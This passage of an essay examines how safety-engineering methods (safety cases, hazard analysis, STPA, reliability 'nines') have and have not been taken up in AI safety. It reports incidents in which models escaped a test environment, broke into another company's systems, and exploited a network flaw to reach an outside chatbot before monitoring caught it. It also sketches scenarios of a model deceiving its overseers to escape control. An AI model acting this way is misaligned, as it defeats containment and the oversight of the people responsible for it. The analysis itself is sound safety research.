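Companies adopted the idea in their policies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment from Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

OpenAI went further in 2026, after several failures of its own. In July, one of its research models escaped a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear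 power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and the kind of evidence changes between stages. 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Staff use gives a model access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company then depends more on the model's own behaviour.

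| | What it asks for | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore law, from 1992 | A safety case for each installation | The regulator, which has to accept it before operation |
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | An argument of one or more of the four kinds | A regulator or other decision-maker, who also considers the opposing case |
| UK AI Security Institute, from 2024 | No formal requirement, but sample arguments and templates | Nobody has to approve a developer's case |
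| Anthropic, 2025 | An affirmative case about misaligned goals | The company, with high-risk cases going to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Evidence about the model and safeguards before each new stage | The company, with oversight by a board committee |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject the group's recommendations about safeguards. Outside testers also test OpenAI's most capable models before release. But none of these reviewers has both the offshore regulator's independence from the operator and its power to prevent the operator from starting.

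An incident in September shows why a good reviewer of a containment case would look for evidence about how long detection takes. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a flaw in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35-second figure is useful evidence about the last step, but if detection took 15 minutes again, the faster halt would make little difference to what an agent could do before anyone noticed.

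### Arguing towards a conclusion

Leveson made the best-known objection to safety cases in her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend, through confirmation bias, to look for evidence that it is and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Hazard analysts instead assume that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause a loss.

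The objection gained force from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the inquiry, recalled in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach. The Nimrod had a safety case, but *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer.

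Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. He recommended making safety cases shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to remind their writers to look for risks. The loss is therefore good evidence that a safety case can give false comfort, but weaker evidence against the method itself.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Habli and Hawkins also worked on AMLAS, so they had a professional interest in defending safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, describing a case free from this bias as "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

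Confirmation bias may also affect the reviewer. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Rae and Ladkin (2014) debated Leveson's suggestion that regulators who read a safety case adopt its writers' way of thinking. Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a related message, reported no sign of systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. This was one person's experience, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes a few years later showed that civil aviation regulators could also accept a manufacturer's misleading argument. Confirmation bias is probably a risk whenever a company presents evidence about its own product, whether or not it calls the result a safety case.

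*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

A better remedy is to have someone try to prove the case wrong. Another message in the 2014 discussion suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Clymer and colleagues recommended that a separate team prepare a "risk case" arguing that the AI is dangerous, so that the decision-maker hears both sides. In the hospital, such a team would have a strong reason to ask how nurses perform when they don't know they are being tested. The hidden verification data in AMLAS serves a similar purpose, but only for the model.

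The team also needs access to the evidence and must have no stake in the launch date. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a model that had not met its safety standard. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. That month, OpenAI also announced its support for Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. An auditor who can only advise would still have less power than the inspectors who, since 1992, have decided whether an oil platform in British waters may operate.

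## Safety engineering in textbooks and courses

Introductions to AI safety covered little safety engineering before 2022. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, led much of the effort to change this. He co-wrote a guide for researchers and launched an online course in 2022, co-wrote a long paper on catastrophic risks in 2023, and published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in 2024.

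In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) complained that writing on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". They offered ideas from risk analysis and system safety that had "withstood the test of time across dozens of industries". A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had expected software safety methods not to generalise to machine learning. The two views are compatible if general ideas transfer better than specific procedures, because the guide mostly teaches general ideas.

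### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika break down the risk from a particular hazard like this:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Here, "hazard" means how common and severe the danger is, "exposure" means how much people come into contact with it, and "vulnerability" means how easily it harms them. A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals, building its plant far from towns, or giving workers protective clothing. The invented hospital could use a better ranking model, limit how long anyone waits without a check, or treat obvious symptoms on arrival so that a delay does less damage.

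Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the equation to explain what AI safety research is for. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard. This may help a researcher explain the purpose of a new method, but someone still has to find the hazards of each real system.

A longer version of the equation divides the result by people's ability to cope. Since nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is "limitlessly great". This takes the equation too literally, because they had explained that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". It would also make a one in ten chance of extinction no worse than a one in a million chance, so reducing the first to the second would be pointless.

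In the textbook, Hendrycks again describes such a risk as astronomically large or infinite, but he also suggests a more useful goal of keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01 per cent per century.

### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", a unit they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. If *p* is the probability of success, the number of nines is:

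k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time has four. A 50 per cent success rate equals 0.3 nines. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, which is easy to overlook when comparing 99.9 with 99.99 per cent.

But the number means little until someone has defined what counts as a success and over what period or number of attempts. Engineers call an occasion when a system has to work a "demand". In the hospital, the model and the nurse together miss 1 per cent of urgent patients, or 73 a year. If a failure means at least one undetected urgent patient, the same hospital can have almost four nines or none:

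| Unit | Chance of failure | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| One patient of any kind | 0.02% | 3.7 |
| One urgent patient | 1% | 2 |
| One day | 18% | 0.7 |
| One year | Almost 100% | 0 |

The textbook is inconsistent about how it measures reliability. Hendrycks first defines the reliability of a self-driving car as the probability that it makes any given decision correctly, but then describes a system with three nines of reliability as "functioning 99.9% of the time". A car that makes ten decisions a second and gets 99.9% of them right makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. A car that functions 99.9% of the time could instead be out of service for about nine hours a year, which might be safe.

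Hendrycks and Mazeika make the bolder claim that, if existential catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. The ratio is right, but how long civilisation lasts also depends on the period the nines cover. Four nines (99.99 per cent) per year would give an average of 10,000 years, while four nines per decision would give much less if an AI made a million decisions a day and any mistake could be fatal. Hendrycks's goal of 0.01 per cent per century avoids this problem because it specifies both the loss and the period.

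Nines are still useful for comparing two versions of a system that do the same job under the same conditions, but less useful for adding up protections. Hendrycks suggests that each layer of defence often removes about 90 per cent of the remaining risk, and so adds one nine. His examples are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and having other AIs watch for misbehaviour. Three such layers would give three nines if they failed independently, but only about 1.7 if a fifth of each layer's failures had a cause common to all three.

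The three layers also guard against different hazards. Refusal training is meant to stop a person from misusing the model, while an artificial conscience is meant to stop the model from harming people while pursuing its own objective. One may never get the chance to catch a failure of the other, so their nines cannot simply be added.

### Design principles and indirect causes

Hendrycks and Mazeika list seven design principles: redundancy, defence in depth, transparency, least privilege, loose coupling, separation of duties and fail-safes. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Separation of duties means nobody can misuse the whole system alone. In the textbook, Hendrycks illustrates it with two chemicals that explode when mixed, which a laboratory keeps in separate cupboards controlled by different people.

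These principles are more specific about access and authority than Varshney's four strategies. They are also fairly easy to apply to AI agents, since a developer doesn't need to understand an agent's neural network to decide which files it may open.

The textbook adds "antifragility", the ability to improve after setbacks, but warns that a system that keeps learning can also learn bad behaviour, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did within 16 hours of its release.

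The guide also includes a simplified version of Leveson's sociotechnical control structure. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it less to find hazards than to argue that research can improve safety indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper or strengthening an organisation's safety culture. They think not every paper should have to fix a specific failure, because accidents rarely have one root cause.

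That is a fair reading of Leveson, but it makes claims about the value of research hard to test, because almost any paper on safety could improve safety culture a little. An engineer who claims that a change will improve a hospital's safety culture can at least survey the staff before and after it.

### A questionnaire about research

The guide's most practical part is the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-question form that researchers fill in about their own papers. Some questions ask for written answers and others have boxes to tick.

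| Question | What researchers consider | Closest part of a hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the work should reduce existential risk | None, since analysts start from losses |
| 2 | Which hazards or failure modes it affects directly | The list of hazards |
| 3 | Which wider factors it affects indirectly | The organisations in a control structure |
| 4 | A future scenario in which it could save many lives | A loss scenario, but with the loss prevented |
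| 5 | Whether the findings are fragile | A check on whether a safeguard works |
| 6 | Whether it is implausible that any system could greatly outperform people at the task | None |
| 7 | Whether the method depends on reliable people or expert supervision | Human error as a possible cause |
| 8 | Whether it sacrifices performance or economic value | Commercial pressure as a possible cause |
| 9–14 | Whether the work also makes AI more capable in general | None |
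| 15 | Other uncertainties | A statement of assumptions |

Researchers use an X-Risk Sheet to argue that the research in a paper is worthwhile, whereas a hazard analysis derives safety requirements from a system's possible losses. Researchers filling in the sheet also do not have to search for hazards, because the instructions for the second question include about twenty suggestions, such as power-seeking AI and colluding AIs.

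One completed sheet covers adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on deliberately altered pictures. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a future AI might exploit flaws in whatever measure of human values its developers use, and that similar training could make the measure harder to exploit. They acknowledge that the kind of alteration used in the experiments may be irrelevant to that problem. They tick the box for competitive pressure because the method makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train.

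This is a candid assessment of a research idea that a funder could learn from. It would not help a hospital that wanted to use the classifier on X-rays, because the hospital would need to know what happens when the classifier makes a mistake and who would notice.

The questions about capabilities address a problem particular to AI research, where a technique that makes a language model more truthful may also make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring effects on both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher with a new anomaly detector should check whether it finds anomalies better than other models with the same accuracy on ordinary images. This check is more rigorous than most of the sheet because it can give a clear negative result.

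Self-assessment has the same weakness as a safety case, since researchers have reasons to think well of their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly address this by asking researchers to describe a way their work could make things worse. Some of the sample answers are rather mild. Both men worked on a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, and the answer on its sheet mentions only that the team made a software library more efficient.

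### The online course

The Center for AI Safety released *Introduction to ML Safety* later in 2022 for students who already knew some machine learning. Its hazard analysis section has three lectures, on breaking down risk, accident models and black swans (rare, severe events that most people fail to foresee). The lecture on accident models covers FMEA, bow tie diagrams, the Swiss cheese model and STAMP. *Summary of ML Safety Course* illustrates the risk equation with flu. Meeting more people who may carry the virus increases exposure, and old age increases vulnerability.

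The teaching team deliberately kept this material general. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* says it is unclear how closely AI safety resembles the safety of cars, planes or ordinary software, and recommends a systems view because its "general abstract safety lessons" have applied across many industries. This is a sensible reason not to copy the rules for aircraft, but a weaker one for leaving out practice, because procedures such as STPA are also meant to work across industries.

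Students wrote code for their robustness and monitoring assignments, including methods for resisting attacks and detecting hidden behaviour in models, while the hazard analysis assignment was a written test of their knowledge. One syllabus put all three hazard analysis lectures in the same week as an introduction, a review of deep learning and two lectures on robustness, which left little time to analyse a system.

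Even so, the course gave safety engineering more attention than Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the best-known alignment course of the time. Ngo's course covered topics such as misaligned goals, learning from human feedback and interpretability, but had no week on hazard analysis.

Varshney's textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) takes a more statistical approach. It introduces safety in terms of harm and uncertainty, as Varshney's 2016 paper did, and uses fictional companies as examples. Readers learn to handle uncertainty about harms. This complements hazard analysis but does not replace the search for hazards.

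### Sixty-two pages on safety engineering

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, presented some of these ideas to a wider audience. It sorts the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Hendrycks's textbook opens with a chapter on the same four categories. The chapter's discussion of organisational risks covers safety culture, high reliability organisations and the Swiss cheese model.

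The textbook's fourth chapter, "Safety Engineering", is 62 pages long and covers the subject in much more detail. These are the accident models and methods it describes:

| Model or method | Approximate length | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese model | 2 pages | Infectious disease, unexpected AI abilities |
| Bow tie diagram | 1 page | A climber's fall, an AI gaming its objective |
| Fault tree | 2 pages | A failed water pump, a fire |
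| Normal accident theory | 1 page | Plugs that prevent wiring errors |
| High reliability organisations | 3 pages | Air traffic control, nuclear plants |
| Rasmussen's risk management framework | 1 page | No worked example |
| STAMP | 2 pages | No worked example |
| STPA | 1 paragraph | No worked example |
| Dekker's "drift into failure" | Half a page | No worked example |

FMEA, which the online course had included, is missing, and the book's index has no entry for safety cases.

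Hendrycks calls the first three approaches useful for some systems but "overly simplistic and outdated" for many modern ones. He cites the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. He recommends looking at whole systems. If people keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, for instance, the organiser should find a larger room rather than ask them to be careful.

Hendrycks also notes that air traffic controllers' good record may not refute Perrow's theory, because the theory concerns tightly coupled systems and controllers leave extra time between landings.

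Hendrycks gives the least practical instruction on the models he considers most suitable for AI. A student could draw a simple bow tie diagram after reading the chapter, but the paragraph on STPA does not cover the whole procedure. It mentions identifying hazards and constructing a control structure, but does not explain how to look for unsafe control actions or write loss scenarios, which make up half the procedure.

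Rare, severe events get about 18 pages, twice as many as all the systemic models together. Hendrycks uses a lottery to show why they are difficult to plan for. A ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning $15 and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 gains about $5 on average. If the chance of losing is really 0.3 per cent, the ticket loses about $15 on average. An error of 0.2 percentage points turns a good bet into a bad one, and few developers could estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI accident that precisely.

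The chapter has no exercises, but the book's website offers quizzes and discussion questions. The chapter's web page, *Safety Engineering* (Hendrycks, 2024), recommends Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These readings would teach a student far more about accidents than the machine learning agendas of 2016 alone.

Adding a practical exercise would not be very difficult. Rismani's analyses of text-to-image software took 10 to 12 hours each, or a little over two weeks of a course that takes five hours a week. A teacher could give each group of students the same description of a hospital and have the groups compare the control structures they draw.

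## Why the vocabulary travelled further than the methods

Between 2016 and 2023, AI safety writers often used terms from safety engineering and sometimes explained them well, but they seldom carried out its procedures on a real system. OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex was the clearest exception at a major AI developer.

At least six things could explain why AI safety writing adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering more widely than its methods. The methods may need a defined system, use and loss, which a general-purpose model lacks. They may need records of past failures. They may assume that a hazard does not plan against the people controlling it. AI safety researchers and safety engineers may not have read each other's work. The methods take labour that no regulator required. Or people may have believed AI was too new for older methods to help.

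### Thirty practitioners and two unfamiliar methods

The most direct evidence comes from people whose job was to manage the harms of machine learning. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 of them, from six companies, between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

The participants improvised much of their work. They had no agreed definition of social and ethical risk. Some meant harm to users or society, some meant a breach of their company's published AI principles, and a few meant a violation of human rights. They usually began by reading about similar technologies and brainstorming what could go wrong. Engineers also tested the model, but they designed new tests for social harms for each project. Participants from four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews.

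The interviewer then introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre, and STPA with a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion. Participants liked the structure that both methods offered. They thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people use a system and that STPA did better on this, though some worried that STPA's control loops would oversimplify social relationships. One researcher said it was hard to divide a large model into functions because "the boundaries are not there anymore". Participants also wondered how either method would work for a language model with no defined application.

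They had more serious doubts about their employers. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for publications, so both had reasons to avoid a slow assessment. It was often unclear who was responsible for checking a component that several teams used, and people who found a problem could not always get it fixed. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

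Martelaro and colleagues (2022) had interviewed eight people for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* and found similar obstacles, including weak incentives and the speed of development. They were more pessimistic about the methods, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

Rismani and colleagues' participants had no expertise in safety engineering and could not have learned STPA in fifteen minutes. They were better able to judge what their colleagues would put up with, so the study is stronger evidence about companies than about the methods. It provides little evidence about existential risk writers, who worked in different organisations with different incentives.

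### Ten techniques for AGI companies

Koessler and Schuett approached the question from the other side in July 2023 by asking which established techniques would suit companies trying to build AGI. They started with an international standard on risk assessment and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100 candidates. They excluded techniques that covered only business risks, neglected rare disasters, checked people's performance of routine tasks or dealt mainly with hardware reliability. Ten remained:

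| Technique | What a company does | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects and combines experts' judgements, mostly forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Rates each risk by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Imagines several futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
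| Fishbone method | Works back from a risk by repeatedly asking why it might happen | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws the causes and consequences of an issue and how they interact | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Maps the controls before and after an unwanted event | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
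| STPA | Looks for ways that control of a whole system could fail | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Gives staff standard questions for recurring decisions | Encouraged |

Koessler and Schuett's three strongest recommendations were for techniques that a company can use without describing its system in much detail. They only encouraged the use of STPA, which requires a detailed description. They thought STPA suited complex systems but took a long time to learn and apply, so they advised companies to start with bow tie analysis and use STPA for the harder issues.

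This advice is practical for a company doing very little, but the easier techniques also have weaknesses. A company that lists "the model escapes" as one risk in a risk matrix may rate it as probable. If it lists ten routes of escape separately, each may look remote, although the danger is the same. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping the level of detail consistent for this reason.

The review assumed that AGI companies already used some of these techniques but did not investigate which ones. It therefore shows what informed outsiders considered feasible in 2023, not what companies were doing.

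### No fixed use and no record of failures

*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports on a January 2023 workshop that brought safety engineers together with AI researchers and lawyers. The participants' worry about models without a defined application supports the first explanation, as does the difficulty of defining a safe AI system. An aircraft is safe if it arrives without hurting its passengers or the environment. An AI system might count as safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, or if it does less harm than whatever it replaces. Someone starting a hazard analysis would have to choose one of these definitions before listing any losses.

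Many of the systems that people worried about in these years had a defined use. Software that scores defendants or ranks patients does one job in one kind of institution, so the lack of a defined use can't explain why such systems so seldom received a published hazard analysis. Hazard analysis was also possible for general-purpose models, though it took extra work because the analyst had to set a boundary that the product lacked. OpenAI analysed Codex, and Rismani and colleagues later applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software by choosing particular stages of development and a particular user.

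Failure data was also scarce. Einarsson and colleagues wrote that developers repeated known mistakes because historical documentation was lacking. The problem was worse for AGI. *The risks associated with artificial general intelligence*, a systematic review, found only sixteen eligible peer-reviewed articles, consisting of philosophical discussions, modelling work and assessments of existing frameworks. Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative techniques partly because AI catastrophes "have never happened before".

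The lack of data is a good reason why nobody estimated a beta factor for alignment methods and why Barrett and Baum left the probabilities out of their fault tree, but it is a poor reason to skip STPA or a fault tree without numbers. Koessler and Schuett suggested keeping the risk matrix but rating how vulnerable a company is to each risk instead of how likely the risk is. Some data did exist for systems already in use. The AI Incident Database had been collecting reported failures for years, and a hospital could measure how often its nurses caught a model's mistakes.

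### A hazard that plans

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the usual distinction: safety deals with unintentional failures, security deals with adversaries, and each has its own methods. An AI that works against its overseers belongs partly in both categories, unlike a pressure tank, which does not try to get around its relief valve. Yampolskiy and Fox had dismissed simple constraints for much the same reason.

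The possibility that machines might scheme was not the main obstacle to borrowing safety engineering methods. Existential risk writers worried most about scheming, yet they produced the most detailed fault trees of the period. The machine learning researchers who cited no hazard analysis in 2016 were writing about cleaning robots, which were unlikely to scheme.

The methods can also include deception as a cause. Koessler and Schuett sketched an STPA of a training run in which the loss is a model escaping human control. One unsafe control action is failing to respond to a warning, possibly because the model has deceived the person responsible. In another example, a researcher secretly comes to believe that a model is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it. Writing down such a scenario doesn't show how to prevent it, and a clever adversary may find one that nobody wrote down.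 These problems limit how much confidence an analysis can give, but they don't explain why so few people tried one.

### Separate literatures

Judging by their reference lists, the machine learning agendas hardly drew on safety engineering. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observed that safety engineers and the machine learning engineers who build components for them often take different approaches, and recommended a curriculum covering both. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, was similarly separate. *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, which drew on the views of ten AI safety researchers, found little evidence that the discipline was influencing AGI development.

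Two larger studies measure a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined coauthorship, not citations, in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had published work that used terms from both fields.

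Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far each of about 3,500 papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper received the lowest score if it never mentioned the other field, which a paper on blurred images could easily do without refusing to discuss anything. They also warn that one field may reinvent the other's ideas when the two coexist without engaging. Something similar happened when Amodei and colleagues described common-cause failure without using the term.

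Neither study counts safety engineering as a separate field, so neither can show how often AI researchers read work from it. Researchers who read about the methods also do not necessarily use them. Hendrycks read Leveson and taught her accident model, but his course did not have students analyse a system. Practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues heard about the methods and liked them, but doubted that their companies would adopt them. The separation between the literatures better explains why AI safety writing barely mentioned safety engineering in 2016 than why later work often mentioned it without applying it.

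### Labour that nobody required

Engineers often applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to self-driving cars, even though these also used neural networks. Hong and colleagues note that outside traditional safety-critical fields such as autonomous vehicles, most studies only discuss how people might use hazard analysis. Car makers had safety standards to meet and staff who knew how to meet them, which most AI developers lacked.

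MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) similarly contrasts machine learning, which "is not a mature industry", with mature industries, which do not begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. Rismani and colleagues also point out that the car and medical device industries adopted safety engineering alongside regulatory and organisational changes.

Cars may have received more hazard analysis than language models because of their industry's habits and obligations, or because a car has a clearer purpose and can kill someone in a more obvious way. Software for courts and hospitals helps to separate these explanations. It often had a clear purpose and could do serious harm, yet it seems to have received much less hazard analysis than cars did. That points towards industry habits and obligations, though a proper test would compare similar products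 under different rules.

Labour alone is a less convincing explanation. Rismani's analyses of text-to-image software were fairly quick, and OpenAI could afford to have dozens of outside experts test GPT-4. Companies had the money but no reason to spend it on a procedure that might delay a launch and that nobody outside would ask to see.

### Too new for the old methods

Hendrycks and colleagues stated this explanation most plainly in 2021, when they wrote that they did not expect software safety methods to generalise to machine learning. Kroll and colleagues see the same belief across much of the field.

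*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a more careful argument for keeping the fields apart. It accepts that many technical projects in AI safety are safety engineering, but argues that defining the whole field as a branch of engineering would exclude other work that aims to prevent harm from AI. This is a reasonable objection to the definition, but it doesn't justify avoiding engineering methods such as fault trees.

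The belief was also far from universal. In January 2016 Varshney compared machine learning systems with power plants and highways, and participants in Einarsson's workshop agreed that the AI community should learn from safety workers in older fields. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, treats AI safety as a natural extension of existing safety practice. In the 2023 expert survey that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98 per cent of the 51 respondents agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deployment.

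Newness has not usually stopped safety engineers, who developed much of their discipline for ballistic missiles and nuclear reactors when both were new. Busy researchers may not have looked at the old methods because they believed AI was different, but that doesn't explain why people who thought the methods useful still did not use them.

### Authority without obligations

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established methods and definitions with vaguer ones that keep the old names. Terms such as "safety case" suggest that a system meets the standards of aviation or defence. An official who trusts the term may approve a system that has only a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military uses, where the official could be approving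 software that helps select targets.

Their argument depends on what the original terms require, and draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. He proposed, for example, that nuclear power should never expose people to more risk than they normally accept in daily life, or about one death a year for every 10,000 people. A safety case then has to show that a particular system meets such a threshold.

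Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when the target should come first. They also criticise Anthropic's plan to argue that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the plan doesn't define or quantify the phrase.

A numerical safety target requires more specific evidence than a general promise of safety. At the strictest of the safety levels that Khlaaf and West reproduce, a protection may fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when it is needed. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a single failure, under conditions that resemble real use. One failure in the first thousand would cast serious doubt on the claim. It is much harder to say what test result would count against a promise to avoid large-scale catastrophe.

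The criticism of the new definitions is mostly persuasive, but Khlaaf and West's account of the motives behind them is less so. They write that the definitions serve to speed up military adoption, but they support this mainly by pointing out who benefits, and their clearest examples come from company frameworks published after the period in question. A graduate student who drew a Swiss cheese diagram in 2021 was not trying to satisfy a regulator. In 2023, Khlaaf had described a less deliberate process, in which developers treat a system that does what they intended as safe, and so neglect the harm it can do while working as intended.

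A more charitable reading is that loose borrowing often comes before proper use, as it did with some terms. FMEA was used with invented clients in 2020 and in a real manufacturing project in 2024. "Safety case" received a passing mention in 2014, and templates were published ten years later. Khlaaf and West acknowledge one attempt to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but they object that it still sets no concrete threshold and leaves AI advisers to judge what risk is acceptable.

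Other terms, such as "safety margin" and "red team", stayed loose or became looser. Even when a term came to be used properly, loose use may not have been the cause, since engineers in a factory could have learned FMEA from their own industry. Loose use can plausibly lead to proper use when someone keeps correcting the term and others have a reason to listen.

### What changed after 2023

The years since the first frontier safety framework provide a rough test of two possible obstacles to using the methods. The leading models were still general-purpose, and records of serious AI failures were still limited. If either obstacle had made the methods unusable, their use should have changed little.

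Some methods spread anyway. By January 2026, there was enough work on safety cases for AI to support a systematic review, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Researchers, including Rismani and colleagues, also applied STPA to a wider range of systems.

This weakens the claim that general-purpose models made the methods impossible. It doesn't rule out a milder version, because the people who succeeded narrowed the question first. The British template for a safety case, for instance, covers only help with cyberattacks, not everything a model might do. The shortage of data also looks like a weaker explanation, except in the case of probability estimates, which remain rare and uncertain.

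The weakest explanation for the methods' more limited spread is that they don't work against AI systems that can plan. Concern about AI systems deceiving their overseers was a major reason for later work that used them, and a safety case based on control starts by assuming that the model might try to cause harm. The methods may still fail against a very capable adversary, but that possibility did not deter people from using them.

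The evidence that separate literatures held the methods back is mixed. Roytburg and Miller's data runs to 2025 and still shows a wide gap between AI safety and AI ethics, so that gap did not have to close before methods could spread. A few people who knew both AI and safety engineering may have been enough to spread them. Khlaaf, for example, worked on the Codex analysis, its successor and an assurance framework for autonomous systems.

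Of the possible explanations, incentives fit the evidence best. Companies adopted safety cases, which suited their new public commitments, and mostly kept the power to judge them. They published much less hazard analysis, which no commitment clearly required. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) found a similar pattern in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which acknowledged system safety in the body but not in its summary or recommendations. Companies adopted safety cases without a legal duty to do so, which shows that regulators are not the only ones who can make them act.

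It is hard to credit the frameworks alone, because several other things changed at the same time. Governments set up institutes that paid researchers to write templates. The European Union's AI Act distinguished an AI model from the system around it, and developers began publishing documents about whole systems as well as models. More capable models made the dangers easier to take seriously. Language models also reduced the effort needed for some of the work, as Hong and colleagues found when they used one to list hazards.
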